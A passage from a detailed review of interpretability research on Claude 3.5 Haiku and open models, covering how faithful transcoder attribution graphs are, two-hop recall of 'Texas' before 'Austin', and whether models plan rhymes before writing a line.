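When both kinds of transcoder were trained on GPT-2 Small under otherwise matched conditions, the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer version spread its features evenly. In cross-layer graphs for several dozen prompts on Google's Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all the support for the model's chosen word. In the per-layer graphs, support built up steadily through the model. However, different groups had trained the two Gemma transcoders,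 so the cross-layer design may not account for the whole difference.

The per-layer and cross-layer graphs led to very different interpretations of how Gemma predicted "sell" in the MIT licence, a standard open-source software text that contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". The per-layer graph contained general features for present-tense verbs in lists. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling", and a similar intervention on an invented licence also pushed Gemma towards "-ing" forms. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and looked like pure memorisation. The researchers can't be sure which graph is right. The effect on the invented text favours the per-layer account, but Gemma could be sensitive to those features without normally relying on them.

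Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a milder version in 18L, their smaller research model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a per-layer transcoder produced a seven-step path consisting only of "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in layer 1. They regard this mainly as an advantage, because seven copies of one idea make a graph harder to read without explaining much. But the per-layer graph also showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show. They write that if this reinforcement also happens in 18L, the cross-layer transcoder is unfaithful there.

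### Measuring the mismatch

Ameisen and colleagues also tried to measure faithfulness. In one test, they took the graphs for 20 prompts, switched off each feature in turn, and recorded the effect on later features in the underlying model. The graphs' estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects, where 1 would mean that both put the pairs of features in the same order. Ameisen and colleagues do not name the model they used for this figure, but the example graphs they publish with their evaluations come from 18L.

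The 0.72 result is encouraging, but the test ignored signs, so a feature that suppressed another would still have counted as a success even if the graph showed it exciting that feature. Each intervention also covered three layers, so some of the agreement was automatic, as it is in constrained patching generally.

A second test compared the whole of 18L with its local replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues made the same disturbance in both and compared the changes that followed. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means their directions are unrelated. The squared error was about 40% of the size of the true change. The gap widened with each further layer. The direction of the effects became less accurate gradually, but their size could become badly wrong, possibly because the local replacement model holds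 fixed the divisors that rescale the residual stream.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that these figures fit poorly with the success of the interventions in the case studies. The mismatch probably arises partly because those experiments mainly tested the direction of effects, not their size. On this evidence, a link across a few layers deserves more trust than a chain through most of the model.

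Per-layer transcoders did about as well as cross-layer ones in the second test, and their errors accumulated slightly faster over many layers. This counts against simply concluding that cross-layer transcoders are less faithful. Nobody has published the same comparison for Haiku, but its transcoder's reconstruction error was nearly twice as large as in 18L, so there is little reason to expect a better result.

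More recent results are less favourable to per-layer transcoders as well. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how closely the Jacobian of a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B matched that of the real MLP. The similarity was only about 0.3 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and nearly all of it came from features that were close copies of single neurons. The remaining features together reached about 0.05. When the researchers retrained a transcoder from different random starting weights, only about 22,000 out of a million features had a close match in the second run.

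Olah had warned against expecting a perfect match, since superposition should blur the Jacobian of a real model, but 0.05 is still very low. If most features that don't copy a neuron are artefacts of training, then much of what transcoders add to neurons is in doubt. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested only the response to very small changes, and they do not claim that the result carries over to cross-layer transcoders. In two cross-layer transcoders, for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, they found that the features that used later layers most resembled single neurons least. They take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, but the evidence is indirect, because a real concept spread over many neurons would also not resemble any single neuron.

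### Goodfire's test on a mechanism that others had worked out

A language model whose mechanism is already partly known provides a test case between toy networks and Haiku. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien worked out how GPT-2 Small predicts the end year of, for example, a war that began in 1711. Certain neurons suppress two-digit endings below 11 and promote those above it. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on the same model to see whether the graph would reveal how those neurons behave.

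The graph did pick out relevant features without any of the laborious experiments that the 2023 study had needed. It traced the decision back to the "11" in "1711", and the most influential features promoted larger numbers. But the features divided up the task differently from the neurons:

- The feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year. It would favour 62 even after a starting year of 90.
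- Some features worked only in a narrow range. One responded only to starting years from 6 to 14, and another only to 11.
- One promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was most active just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".
- One promoted small numbers, which is the reverse of what the task needs, yet it ranked 14th out of 137 for influence.

Goodfire interprets the even-number feature as a general representation of opposites that GPT-2 applies to numbers, but it could equally be an artifact of the transcoder. The team calculated each feature's contribution from the transcoder's weights and did not change the feature in GPT-2 to see whether the prediction changed, so its results don't show which is right. The team also chose features from a single prompt, whereas the 2023 study combined many, so it may have included irrelevant ones. The test supports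 using graphs to find roughly where a calculation happens, but it gives much less support to the idea that the model itself uses these features.

### Which claims about Haiku are exposed

Some of what a graph shows is true of Haiku regardless of the transcoder's errors. If a "Texas" feature is active, Haiku's own residual stream contains the pattern the feature detects, though a researcher may have mislabelled the feature. But the transcoder can misrepresent how features are linked.

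An error that shortens chains hides intermediate steps rather than inventing them, so a step that still appears in a graph does so despite that error. This is a good defence of the claim that Haiku passes through an intermediate step, but it is limited because transcoders can also invent features. In the Boolean network, the transcoder lost the real second step and gained features for whole combinations of a, b, c and d, which no neuron in the network detects. Olah's datapoint feature was also an invention.

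The account of addition is more open to this objection because it relies on features for particular combinations of digits. Claims that Haiku skips a calculation are also more open to it. The graph for the cosine of a large number shows no real calculation, but a transcoder that collapses long chains of steps could produce such a graph even if Haiku had done the calculation. The study of known and unknown names has a different weakness, because it needed unusually strong interventions, which move the model far from the state the graph describes.

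This objection is weaker against the rhyme study because transcoder features, like the MLPs they replace, act within a single token position. Collapsing layers could not move a rhyme word's features to a position before the line begins, though it could hide how Haiku arrives at the word.

In the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the substitute model's bias toward collapsing chains of steps makes the "Texas" step more credible. It also makes the direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" less credible, because a collapsed chain would look just like a shortcut. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report both routes in Gemma 2 2B as well in their Neuronpedia review, but they too relied on transcoders. A more direct check is to suppress the "Texas" features in Haiku and see how much of the support for "Austin" remains.

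## Does the model infer Texas before it says Austin?

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also take a shortcut, by having memorised the ending of a similar sentence or by associating Dallas directly with Austin. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku uses the two steps and a shortcut at the same time. Their experiments give much stronger evidence for the two steps than for the shortcut, and don't show how much each contributes to the answer.

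Researchers call this a two-hop question, and they call the unstated middle term, here Texas, the bridge entity.

### The routes in the graph

The main supernodes in the graph are "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas", "state" and "capital" features respond to words in the prompt. The "Texas" features represent a place that does not appear in the prompt, and the two "say" groups promote words in the output.

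On the two-step route, "Dallas" activates "Texas", and "capital" activates "say a capital", which makes the names of capitals more likely. "Texas" and "say a capital" then together promote "Austin". Neither would single out Austin by itself, since Texas also contains Houston and the world has many other capitals. The shortcut is an edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

The graph does not show why the model draws on "Dallas" and "capital" when it reaches the end of the prompt. Neuronpedia has since made it possible to redraw the Dallas graph with interpretable attention features, but for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, rather than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

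### Suppressing one group at a time

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group in turn, setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal value. They describe these effects:

- Suppressing "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital". Haiku then named the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged.
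- Suppressing "say a capital" made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

The changed answers are more informative than the changed features, because constrained patching makes some of the feature effects automatic. When "Dallas" was suppressed, Haiku still named a capital, but of the wrong place. It stopped naming a capital when "say a capital" was suppressed. There would be little reason to expect these separate effects if Haiku had only memorised the whole sentence.

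These results don't yet show that the "Texas" step matters. Both routes start at "Dallas", so suppressing "Dallas" weakens both of them.

### Replacing Texas with California

If Haiku's answer depends on an internal representation of Texas, replacing that representation with one of another state should change the answer to that state's capital. To find suitable features, Lindsey and colleagues ran the prompt with "Dallas" changed to "Oakland". The new graph had the same layout, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin".

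The researchers then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features. Haiku answered "Sacramento", although the prompt named Dallas and mentioned neither Oakland nor California. When they instead substituted features for Georgia, British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire, Haiku answered "Atlanta", "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", respectively.

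The swaps that needed larger injections all replaced Texas with something other than a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features for these replacements may "fit" less naturally into the circuit this prompt activates. Their guess is reasonable, since the prompt asks about a state, but they did not test it. The swaps between US states are better evidence about how Haiku normally works because they keep the model closer to its usual activity.

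The swap would not show Haiku looking up a capital if "California" features promote "Sacramento" whatever the question. Suppressing the "say a capital" features gives some evidence against this, because it shows that the kind of answer depends on another group of features. An experiment on Llama, described below, gives stronger evidence.

Tests on the model's outputs support the claim that Haiku's internal representation of a U.S. state can control which capital it names. The evidence for this claim is among the strongest in the case studies.

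### How much of the answer runs through Texas

Suppressing the "Texas" features to negative values can't show how much each of the two routes contributes to Haiku's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Austin" gets 2 points of support through "Texas" and 8 through the shortcut, while the runner-up has 5. With the "Texas" features at zero, "Austin" keeps 8 points and stays ahead of the runner-up. At −2 times their normal value, the "Texas" features contribute −4, so "Austin" drops to 4 points and falls behind, even though most of its support normally comes through the shortcut.

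If the shares are reversed, so that "Texas" supplies 8 points and the shortcut 2, "Austin" loses at both zero and −2. An experiment at −2 therefore gives the same result whether the "Texas" route supplies one fifth or four fifths of the support. An experiment at zero would distinguish these cases, but it could still understate the role of Texas, because the features may capture only part of Haiku's representation of the state.

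The California swap has the same weakness. The researchers chose how strongly to suppress one state and inject the other, and a strong enough injection could overwhelm even an important shortcut.

The evidence for the shortcut comes only from the attribution graph, since none of the reported interventions isolates it. The apparent shortcut may just be a "Texas" step that the transcoder skipped.

A shortcut is still likely, because Dallas and Austin must appear together in a lot of text. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues leave out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. That filter would almost certainly exclude the Dallas question. A shortcut would be much less likely for a question about a small town that people rarely mention alongside its state capital.

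### The same test without a transcoder

If the "Texas" step were an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder, it should disappear when researchers trace the computation through the model's own neurons instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the Dallas question this way in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta. They scored individual MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the output and found 257 important ones. They picked 23 of these with especially meaningful descriptions, which formed the same six groups as in Haiku.

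The matching groups are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers picked the neurons by hand and already knew Haiku's groups. Their interventions are more convincing, because changing any group except "state" altered Llama's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed "Texas", for instance, Llama named the capitals of other states.

The researchers then tried a single "say a capital" neuron on 50 questions about different states. By varying its activity between zero and twice its normal value, they could flip the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of the questions. The questions don't name the state, so Llama must have inferred it. The result also counts against the idea that representing a state is enough to produce its capital, because Llama needed something further to get from the state to the capital.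 These experiments are easier to interpret than suppression at a negative multiple because they never reversed the sign of the neuron's activity.

Anthropic's 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a different tool, the "Jacobian lens", and uses it to study silent reasoning in newer Claude models. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the residual stream that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word immediately or later. According to the paper, these directions often reveal concepts that the model is using but has not written. When the directions were suppressed, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning. This supports the general claim that Claude models use unspoken intermediate steps, but it can't confirm that Haiku infers Texas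 before it says Austin.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) reports a similar swap in a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. Researchers showed the model the Canadian flag and asked for the administrative division that contains the country's capital. When they changed the model's internal representation of the country, its answer changed from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". The capital and its region changed together, as they should if the model works them out from the country.

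### A swap test on all fifty states

The Haiku study reports a few swaps, with strengths that suited each case. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) ran a much larger test on Google's Gemma 2 2B. They tried to redirect each state's question to the capital of every other state, for a total of 2,450 swaps (50 × 49). They let attention respond to each change, whereas Ameisen and colleagues held it fixed.

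Birardi and Paulo also tested three other kinds of two-hop question, about the author of the book a character appears in, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of the artist who made a painting. They counted a swap as successful if the first word fragment of the target answer appeared anywhere in the model's continuation. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps. For the "best choice" and "random features" columns, they used the best combination of feature groups for each pair and tried extra strengths where the default failed.

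| Bridge entity | Subject features only | Bridge features only | Answer features only | Bridge and answer | Best choice | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 8.3 | 24.1 | 19.8 | 43.6 | 72.8 | 0.7 |
| Book | 8.9 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 66.7 | 77.8 | 0.0 |
| Company | 0.8 | 9.1 | 16.7 | 34.1 | 41.7 | 7.6 |
| Painter | 3.3 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 18.9 | 1.1 |

The "bridge features only" column most closely matches the California experiment. For states, the swap worked about a quarter of the time at the default strength, far more often than by chance. The 72.8% figure is less relevant to the bridge step because many of the successful combinations included features for the answer itself.

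The low rate for city features is puzzling because both the two-step route and the shortcut start from the city. It suggests that these swaps miss much of what Gemma uses, so a failed swap is poor evidence that a route is absent. Some failures also have simpler explanations. The model rarely gave the capitals of a few states, such as Nevada and Maine, so those capitals were probably hard targets. Features labelled as a company sometimes represented its product instead, so a swap intended to produce the founder of Oculus produced "Rift", the name of its virtual-reality headset.

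The random controls confirm that losing the original answer is weaker evidence than gaining a specific new one. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled features did, but they seldom produced the target answer.

### Whether other two-hop questions work alike

The differences between books and paintings could come from the model or from the tools, but researchers using other methods have also found that models don't process all two-hop questions the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024), researchers changed prompts to refer to a bridge entity, such as Stevie Wonder, only indirectly. In about 70% of cases, recall of that entity increased in the model's later layers.

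A model can recall the bridge entity without using it. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues located the first step in lower layers and the second in upper ones. If the model identifies the bridge entity too late, it may have too few layers left to look up the answer. The researchers tested this by copying a representation from a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model more layers to work with. It then answered some questions it had previously got wrong. The literature review in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise concludes that higher layers often fail to use a correctly retrieved bridge entity. Without the swap, "Texas" features in a graph would therefore be weak evidence that the model uses Texas to reach Austin.

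Models can also answer a two-step question correctly without a detectable intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for intermediate answers in Llama 3 3B with the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer as if it were the last one and lists the highest-scoring words. When the model had to give the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite appeared first. When it had to give the birth year of a film's director, the researchers found no trace of the director, even where the year was correct. The strength of the trace was only weakly related to accuracy across tasks ($r^2 = 0.22$). The logit lens can miss information that a layer stores in another form, so a missing trace doesn't prove that the model skipped the step. Even so, these results are a reason not to assume that every question with the same structure as the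 Dallas one uses a similar circuit.

Some models do combine facts that they can't have memorised together. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni et al., 2024) taught models invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. The invented fact appeared in no earlier text from which the models could have learned a shortcut, so their successes are clearer evidence of two-step recall than the Dallas prompt can provide.

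Training doesn't reliably produce the skill, though. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, trained a standard transformer on an artificial set of facts. The model failed almost every two-hop question whose bridge entity was absent from the two-hop training examples. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8-billion-parameter transformers trained on a trillion tokens reached only about 50% accuracy on a very simple two-hop question where guessing would give 33%. The prompt supplied the facts, so this tested a somewhat different skill from recalling them.

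Larger commercial models have improved at two-hop questions. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt tested them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer without written reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, he reports that Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 31% and GPT-4 9.7%. The Gemini and Opus prompts included a meaningless count from 1 to 300, which let the models do more computation before answering. Without the count, Gemini scored 46% and Opus 17%.

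Greenblatt also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, and it did very poorly. He had deliberately avoided intermediate facts so familiar that a model can recall them almost as soon as it reads the words, such as Andrew Johnson for "17th US president". The link from Dallas to Texas is probably that familiar, so Haiku may have inferred Texas before answering only because that step was unusually easy.

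## Does the model choose a rhyme before writing the line?

Haiku answers the Dallas question with one word, so any intermediate step happens within a single forward pass. Writing a rhyming line takes several. Given the heading "A rhyming couplet:" and the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku adds "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". If it chose "rabbit" before starting the second line, it must have kept that choice while writing the first six words.

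Lindsey and colleagues contrast two ways of writing such a line. In pure improvisation, the model ignores the rhyme until it reaches the last word, then picks one that fits the sense and the sound. In planning, it starts the line by choosing a likely last word, then writes the rest so that this word will fit. They conclude that Haiku planned this couplet, and the evidence for that is good. It is much less clear how often Haiku plans in other poems, and most open models tested by other researchers seem to work differently.

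"Planning" here means that an internal representation of a later word both helps produce that word (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). A model could plan forward without planning backward. The term doesn't imply deliberation.

### "Rabbit" and "habit" at the line break

The attribution graph traces the output "rabbit" back to the end of the first line, where features on the word "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "it", "eet" or "et". These in turn activate features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the newline token, the line break before the second line. The candidate features then feed into "say rabbit" features just before the final word. Both candidates are active at once, so the graph shows two possible rhymes rather than a settled choice.

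The candidate features seem to be ordinary word features, which also activate when "rabbit" or "habit" appears in Haiku's input. That makes them easy to label, but a line about grabbing a carrot might activate "rabbit" by association, whether or not the model uses it later. "Habit" is harder to explain that way, since it has little to do with carrots but rhymes with "grab it". Only an intervention can show whether Haiku uses either feature.

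### Changing the ending from the line break

In their first experiments, Lindsey and colleagues kept Haiku's second line through the word "starving", changed features on the newline, and recorded how the model finished the line.

| Change at the newline | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6%, bandit 3%, savage 3% |
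| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme and inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, followed by flea and monkey |

With both candidates suppressed, Haiku did not strongly favour any completion, but its top choice was the clumsy "crab, it", which still rhymes with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed the rhyme features instead, Haiku still chose hungry animals, but they no longer rhymed. The "rabbit" and "habit" features fell to less than a tenth of their normal activity, as the graph predicts. When the researchers supplied a different rhyme, Haiku chose an animal that fit it.

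The 17% for "green" alone understates the result, because the two longer endings also finish on "green" and bring the total to 41%. Haiku had already written "like a starving", which calls for a noun, so it sometimes added "gremlin" or "rat" before "green".

TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reported that Haiku ended the sentence with "jaguar" when the researchers suppressed the rhyme feature. That was the most likely ending, but its probability was only about one in three.

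The researchers used strong interventions, suppressing features at −10 or −15 times their usual peak and injecting "green" at 15 times its usual peak. Replacing Texas with California took only −2 and +2. As with Texas, suppressing features that far below zero can't show whether Haiku needed them. The experiments do show that activity on the newline can control a word several words later, in the way the graph predicts.

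### Steering one token at a time

Lindsey and colleagues repeated the "green" intervention at each token of the couplet in turn. It changed the ending only when applied at the newline, and had no effect even at tokens closer to the end of the line. This counts against the objection that a strong enough injection of "green" will make a model say "green" wherever it is applied.

The token-by-token test counts against the idea that the "green" feature simply makes Haiku output a word. It also shows that whatever produces the ending reads from the line break in particular. But the test alone can't show that Haiku normally stores a word there, because a model might carry forward anything researchers insert at a line break. The evidence that Haiku does so is that "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before any intervention, and that suppressing them changed the result. The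 two kinds of evidence support each other, though the token-by-token test covers only one couplet.

### Writing towards the word

The experiments so far fix most of the second line in advance, so they test only forward planning. To study backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, for the word "like". In it, the "rabbit" features on the newline promote features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a". The poem is about a man, so a comparison is a natural way to end the line with "rabbit".

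When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku changed its wording to suit "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The original line also begins "His hunger was", so the planned word makes no visible difference until the fourth word. The researchers observed the change in wording in Haiku's output, but they inferred from the attribution graph that comparison features link "rabbit" to "like".

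The researchers then let Haiku rewrite the whole second line under each of the earlier interventions. Haiku restructured the line to end on a word that matched the intervention. They drew 500 samples per experiment, enough to estimate the probability of each ending to within about 4 percentage points. These estimates apply only to this couplet, and more samples of the same line would not show whether the result holds for other poems.

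### The trial in 25 poems

Lindsey and colleagues also tested a random sample of 25 other poems. They injected the features for "rabbit" and "green", and Haiku ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. Since 70% of 25 is not a whole number, they presumably counted each poem twice, once per word, which would make 35 successes out of 50. If so, and treating the 50 trials as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 81%.

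They print a few of the successes:

| First line | End of Haiku's own second line | End with "green" injected | End with "rabbit" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the moon, ending in "light" | "peaceful night" | "the meadow's verdant green" | "the path of a lone white rabbit" |
| About rain, ending in "fall" | "enchanting us all" | "wet and green" | "like a timid hare" |
| About a bot, ending in "Claude" | "never flawed" | "helpful and green" | "chat like a rabbit" |

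Most of these lines lead up to their new endings quite well. "Green" follows naturally from a meadow, and a path can belong to a rabbit. This is good evidence that a word injected at the line break can shape a whole line, and it extends the carrot result well beyond one poem.

The 70% is the rate at which Haiku followed a planned word that the researchers supplied, so it does not show how often Haiku plans on its own. A poem in which Haiku would have improvised could still count as a success. The researchers found planned-word features in about half of the poems they investigated, which is a better guide to how often Haiku plans. The true share could be higher, because the transcoder may have no feature for some planned words, or lower, because the model does not always use an active feature.

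One of the listed successes ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit". The feature may represent the animal more than the word, but then the researchers counted successes more loosely than "the injected planned word" implies. Lindsey and colleagues don't say how many of the other successes ended in a word close to the planned one rather than the planned word itself.

The injected lines also stop rhyming, since neither "green" nor "rabbit" rhymes with "light", "fall" or "Claude". In its public summary, Anthropic describes the "green" line in the carrot couplet as sensible but no longer rhyming. The injected word evidently overrides the rhyme scheme, so the trial tests whether Haiku can write towards a given word, not how it chooses a word that rhymes. The evidence for how it chooses comes from the carrot couplet, where the researchers changed the rhyme features directly.

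### What later researchers count as planning

Whether other models plan depends partly on the definition, and researchers have not settled on one.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, use a demanding test for planning. A feature counts only if it points towards a specific later word and subtracting it changes the very next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output. They gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both conditions at any point in that line. Features that promote "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where they combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion, such as "had to grab". The researchers therefore classify the line as improvised.

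The same model sometimes plans, by this definition, when it writes code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which in Python requires an instruction containing the number 1. A feature for "1" was active several tokens before that number, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma and never wrote the sorting instruction.

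Their method could miss a plan like Haiku's because it considers a feature only if the later word is among those the feature most directly promotes. Haiku's "rabbit" features represent the word generally and act partly through separate "say rabbit" features. The researchers' conclusion about Gemma also rests on a single couplet, the only one they report in detail.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* distinguishes forward planning from backward planning. In forward planning, a representation must cause a specific word or concept to appear later. In backward planning, it must also cause the model to write a context that suits that word or concept. For example, when a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and may need that representation to produce "Austin" later. That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because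 the representation does nothing to produce "is".

They found both halves over very short distances in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter version usually wrote "an", and removing its "accountant" features made it worse at this. The two smallest versions always wrote "a".

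Hanna and Ameisen got a different result for couplets. Using attribution graphs like those for Haiku, they found that the larger Qwen-3 models write most of the second line with little reference to the rhyme. Features that detect the approaching end of the line then cause the model to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line. The larger models did show forward planning, since swapping in the rhyme features of another couplet made them produce the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for ordinary rhyming.

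To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from lines that the models had written while steered towards a new rhyme, and from lines written normally. They then steered the models towards the new rhyme and had them finish both sets of lines. The models produced the new rhyme about equally often in each set, so the steered lines did not lead up to it any better than the normal ones. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the larger Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead in couplets.

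They found a few exceptions, such as a "say night" feature that became active before the model wrote "in the night". Injecting such features into plain children's stories often made the models write the corresponding word, sometimes with a suitable phrase around it. This affects how to interpret Haiku's 70%, because a model can write towards an injected word in prose that didn't call for it, even if it rarely uses such features when writing couplets by itself.

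### A dispute over 23 models

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) attribute planning to models much more readily. They call implicit planning a "universal mechanism" present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models without a transcoder. For each pair of rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged a model's activity at the ends of lines with each rhyme. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activity at a single token of a new poem.

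Steering at the last word of the first line shifted every model tested towards the new rhyme, most of them about as reliably as they normally rhyme. The words before the rhyme changed too. After a first line ending in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

The change of rhyme is weak evidence that the model chooses a rhyme early. The second line has to rhyme with the last word of the first, so altering the representation of that word is much like giving the model a different first line. A model that improvised the second line and used that word only when choosing the ending would change its ending too.

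Maar and colleagues have better evidence for backward planning. They took finished couplets, deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model supply that word again. Even without a first line to rhyme with, the model produced the original rhyme more often than chance. When they ran the same test on the steered lines, it produced the new rhyme nearly as often. The wording of the line must therefore have favoured the rhyme in advance, though perhaps only in its last few words, since a phrase like "bathed in a golden" leaves few likely next words.

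This conflicts with Hanna and Ameisen's result, possibly because the two tests differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word. The model could then rhyme from almost any context, which would hide a modest contribution from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed the rhyme entirely, so even a slight effect of the wording could show up. Together, the results suggest that open models write lines that favour their rhyme, but weakly and often late.

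### Whether the line break matters in other models

Haiku's "rabbit" features were active at the line break, where later researchers have had the most trouble finding a plan. Maar and colleagues could steer all their models at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked more closely at the newline in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to predict the coming rhyme word from a model's activity. The probes worked well at the newline in the largest models of all three families, which shows only that the information is present there.

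To test whether the model uses the activity at one token to choose the rhyme, they ran it on two first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They then copied the activity at that token from the second run into the first and checked whether the new line rhymed with the last word from the second run. The table gives the percentage of lines that did when they copied the activity at every layer at once.

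| Model | Copied at the last word of the first line | Copied at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Gemma-3 27B is the only one of the 14 models tested that clearly relies on the newline. In that model, influence shifts from the last word of the first line to the newline around layer 30 of 62. The others keep using that last word itself while they write the second line.

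Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Copying a single layer's whole state at the newline changed the rhyme in at most 63% of lines. Copying only what the five heads carry from the last word to the newline changed it in 57%, or about 90% as many. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, and neither did patching random sets of heads. The experiments used only five pairs of prompts, so the 63% has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%, and the 90% is even less certain.

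Size alone can't explain which models use the newline, since Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3 70B doesn't. What Gemma stores there is also unclear. The copied activity could represent a chosen word, like "rabbit" in Haiku, or only the sound that the next line has to match, and copying either would change the rhyme. Ma and Rui's result therefore confirms the part of the Haiku account about the line break, but doesn't show that Gemma has picked a word.

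The closest replication of the token-by-token test on Haiku gave a negative result. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) suppressed and injected rhyme features in four open models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. The intervention worked essentially only at the last token before the rhyme and had no effect at the newline. The effect was large enough to change the text in only two of the seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme.

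Jacopin then steered at the newline and let the models write the whole line, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Haiku. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the rhyme did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." None of Haiku's published "green" lines begins with "green". Haiku puts the injected word at the end of the line, and the small models fail to reproduce this part of the finding.

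The comparison isn't exact, because Jacopin chose features by the words they most directly promote, while Lindsey and colleagues found theirs by tracing a graph back from the ending. Jacopin's method tends to select features that make the model output a word immediately. Jacopin therefore also ran a test on Gemma 2 2B that doesn't depend on features, and copied in the model's entire state at the newline from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the change, a difference small enough to be chance. This model is therefore unlikely to keep a usable plan at the newline in a form the transcoder missed.

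Jacopin also criticises the Haiku paper for giving no steering strengths or baseline probabilities. The paper's diagrams give both for the final word of the carrot couplet, so the criticism can apply only to other experiments, such as the token-by-token test.

### How far the other models bear on Haiku

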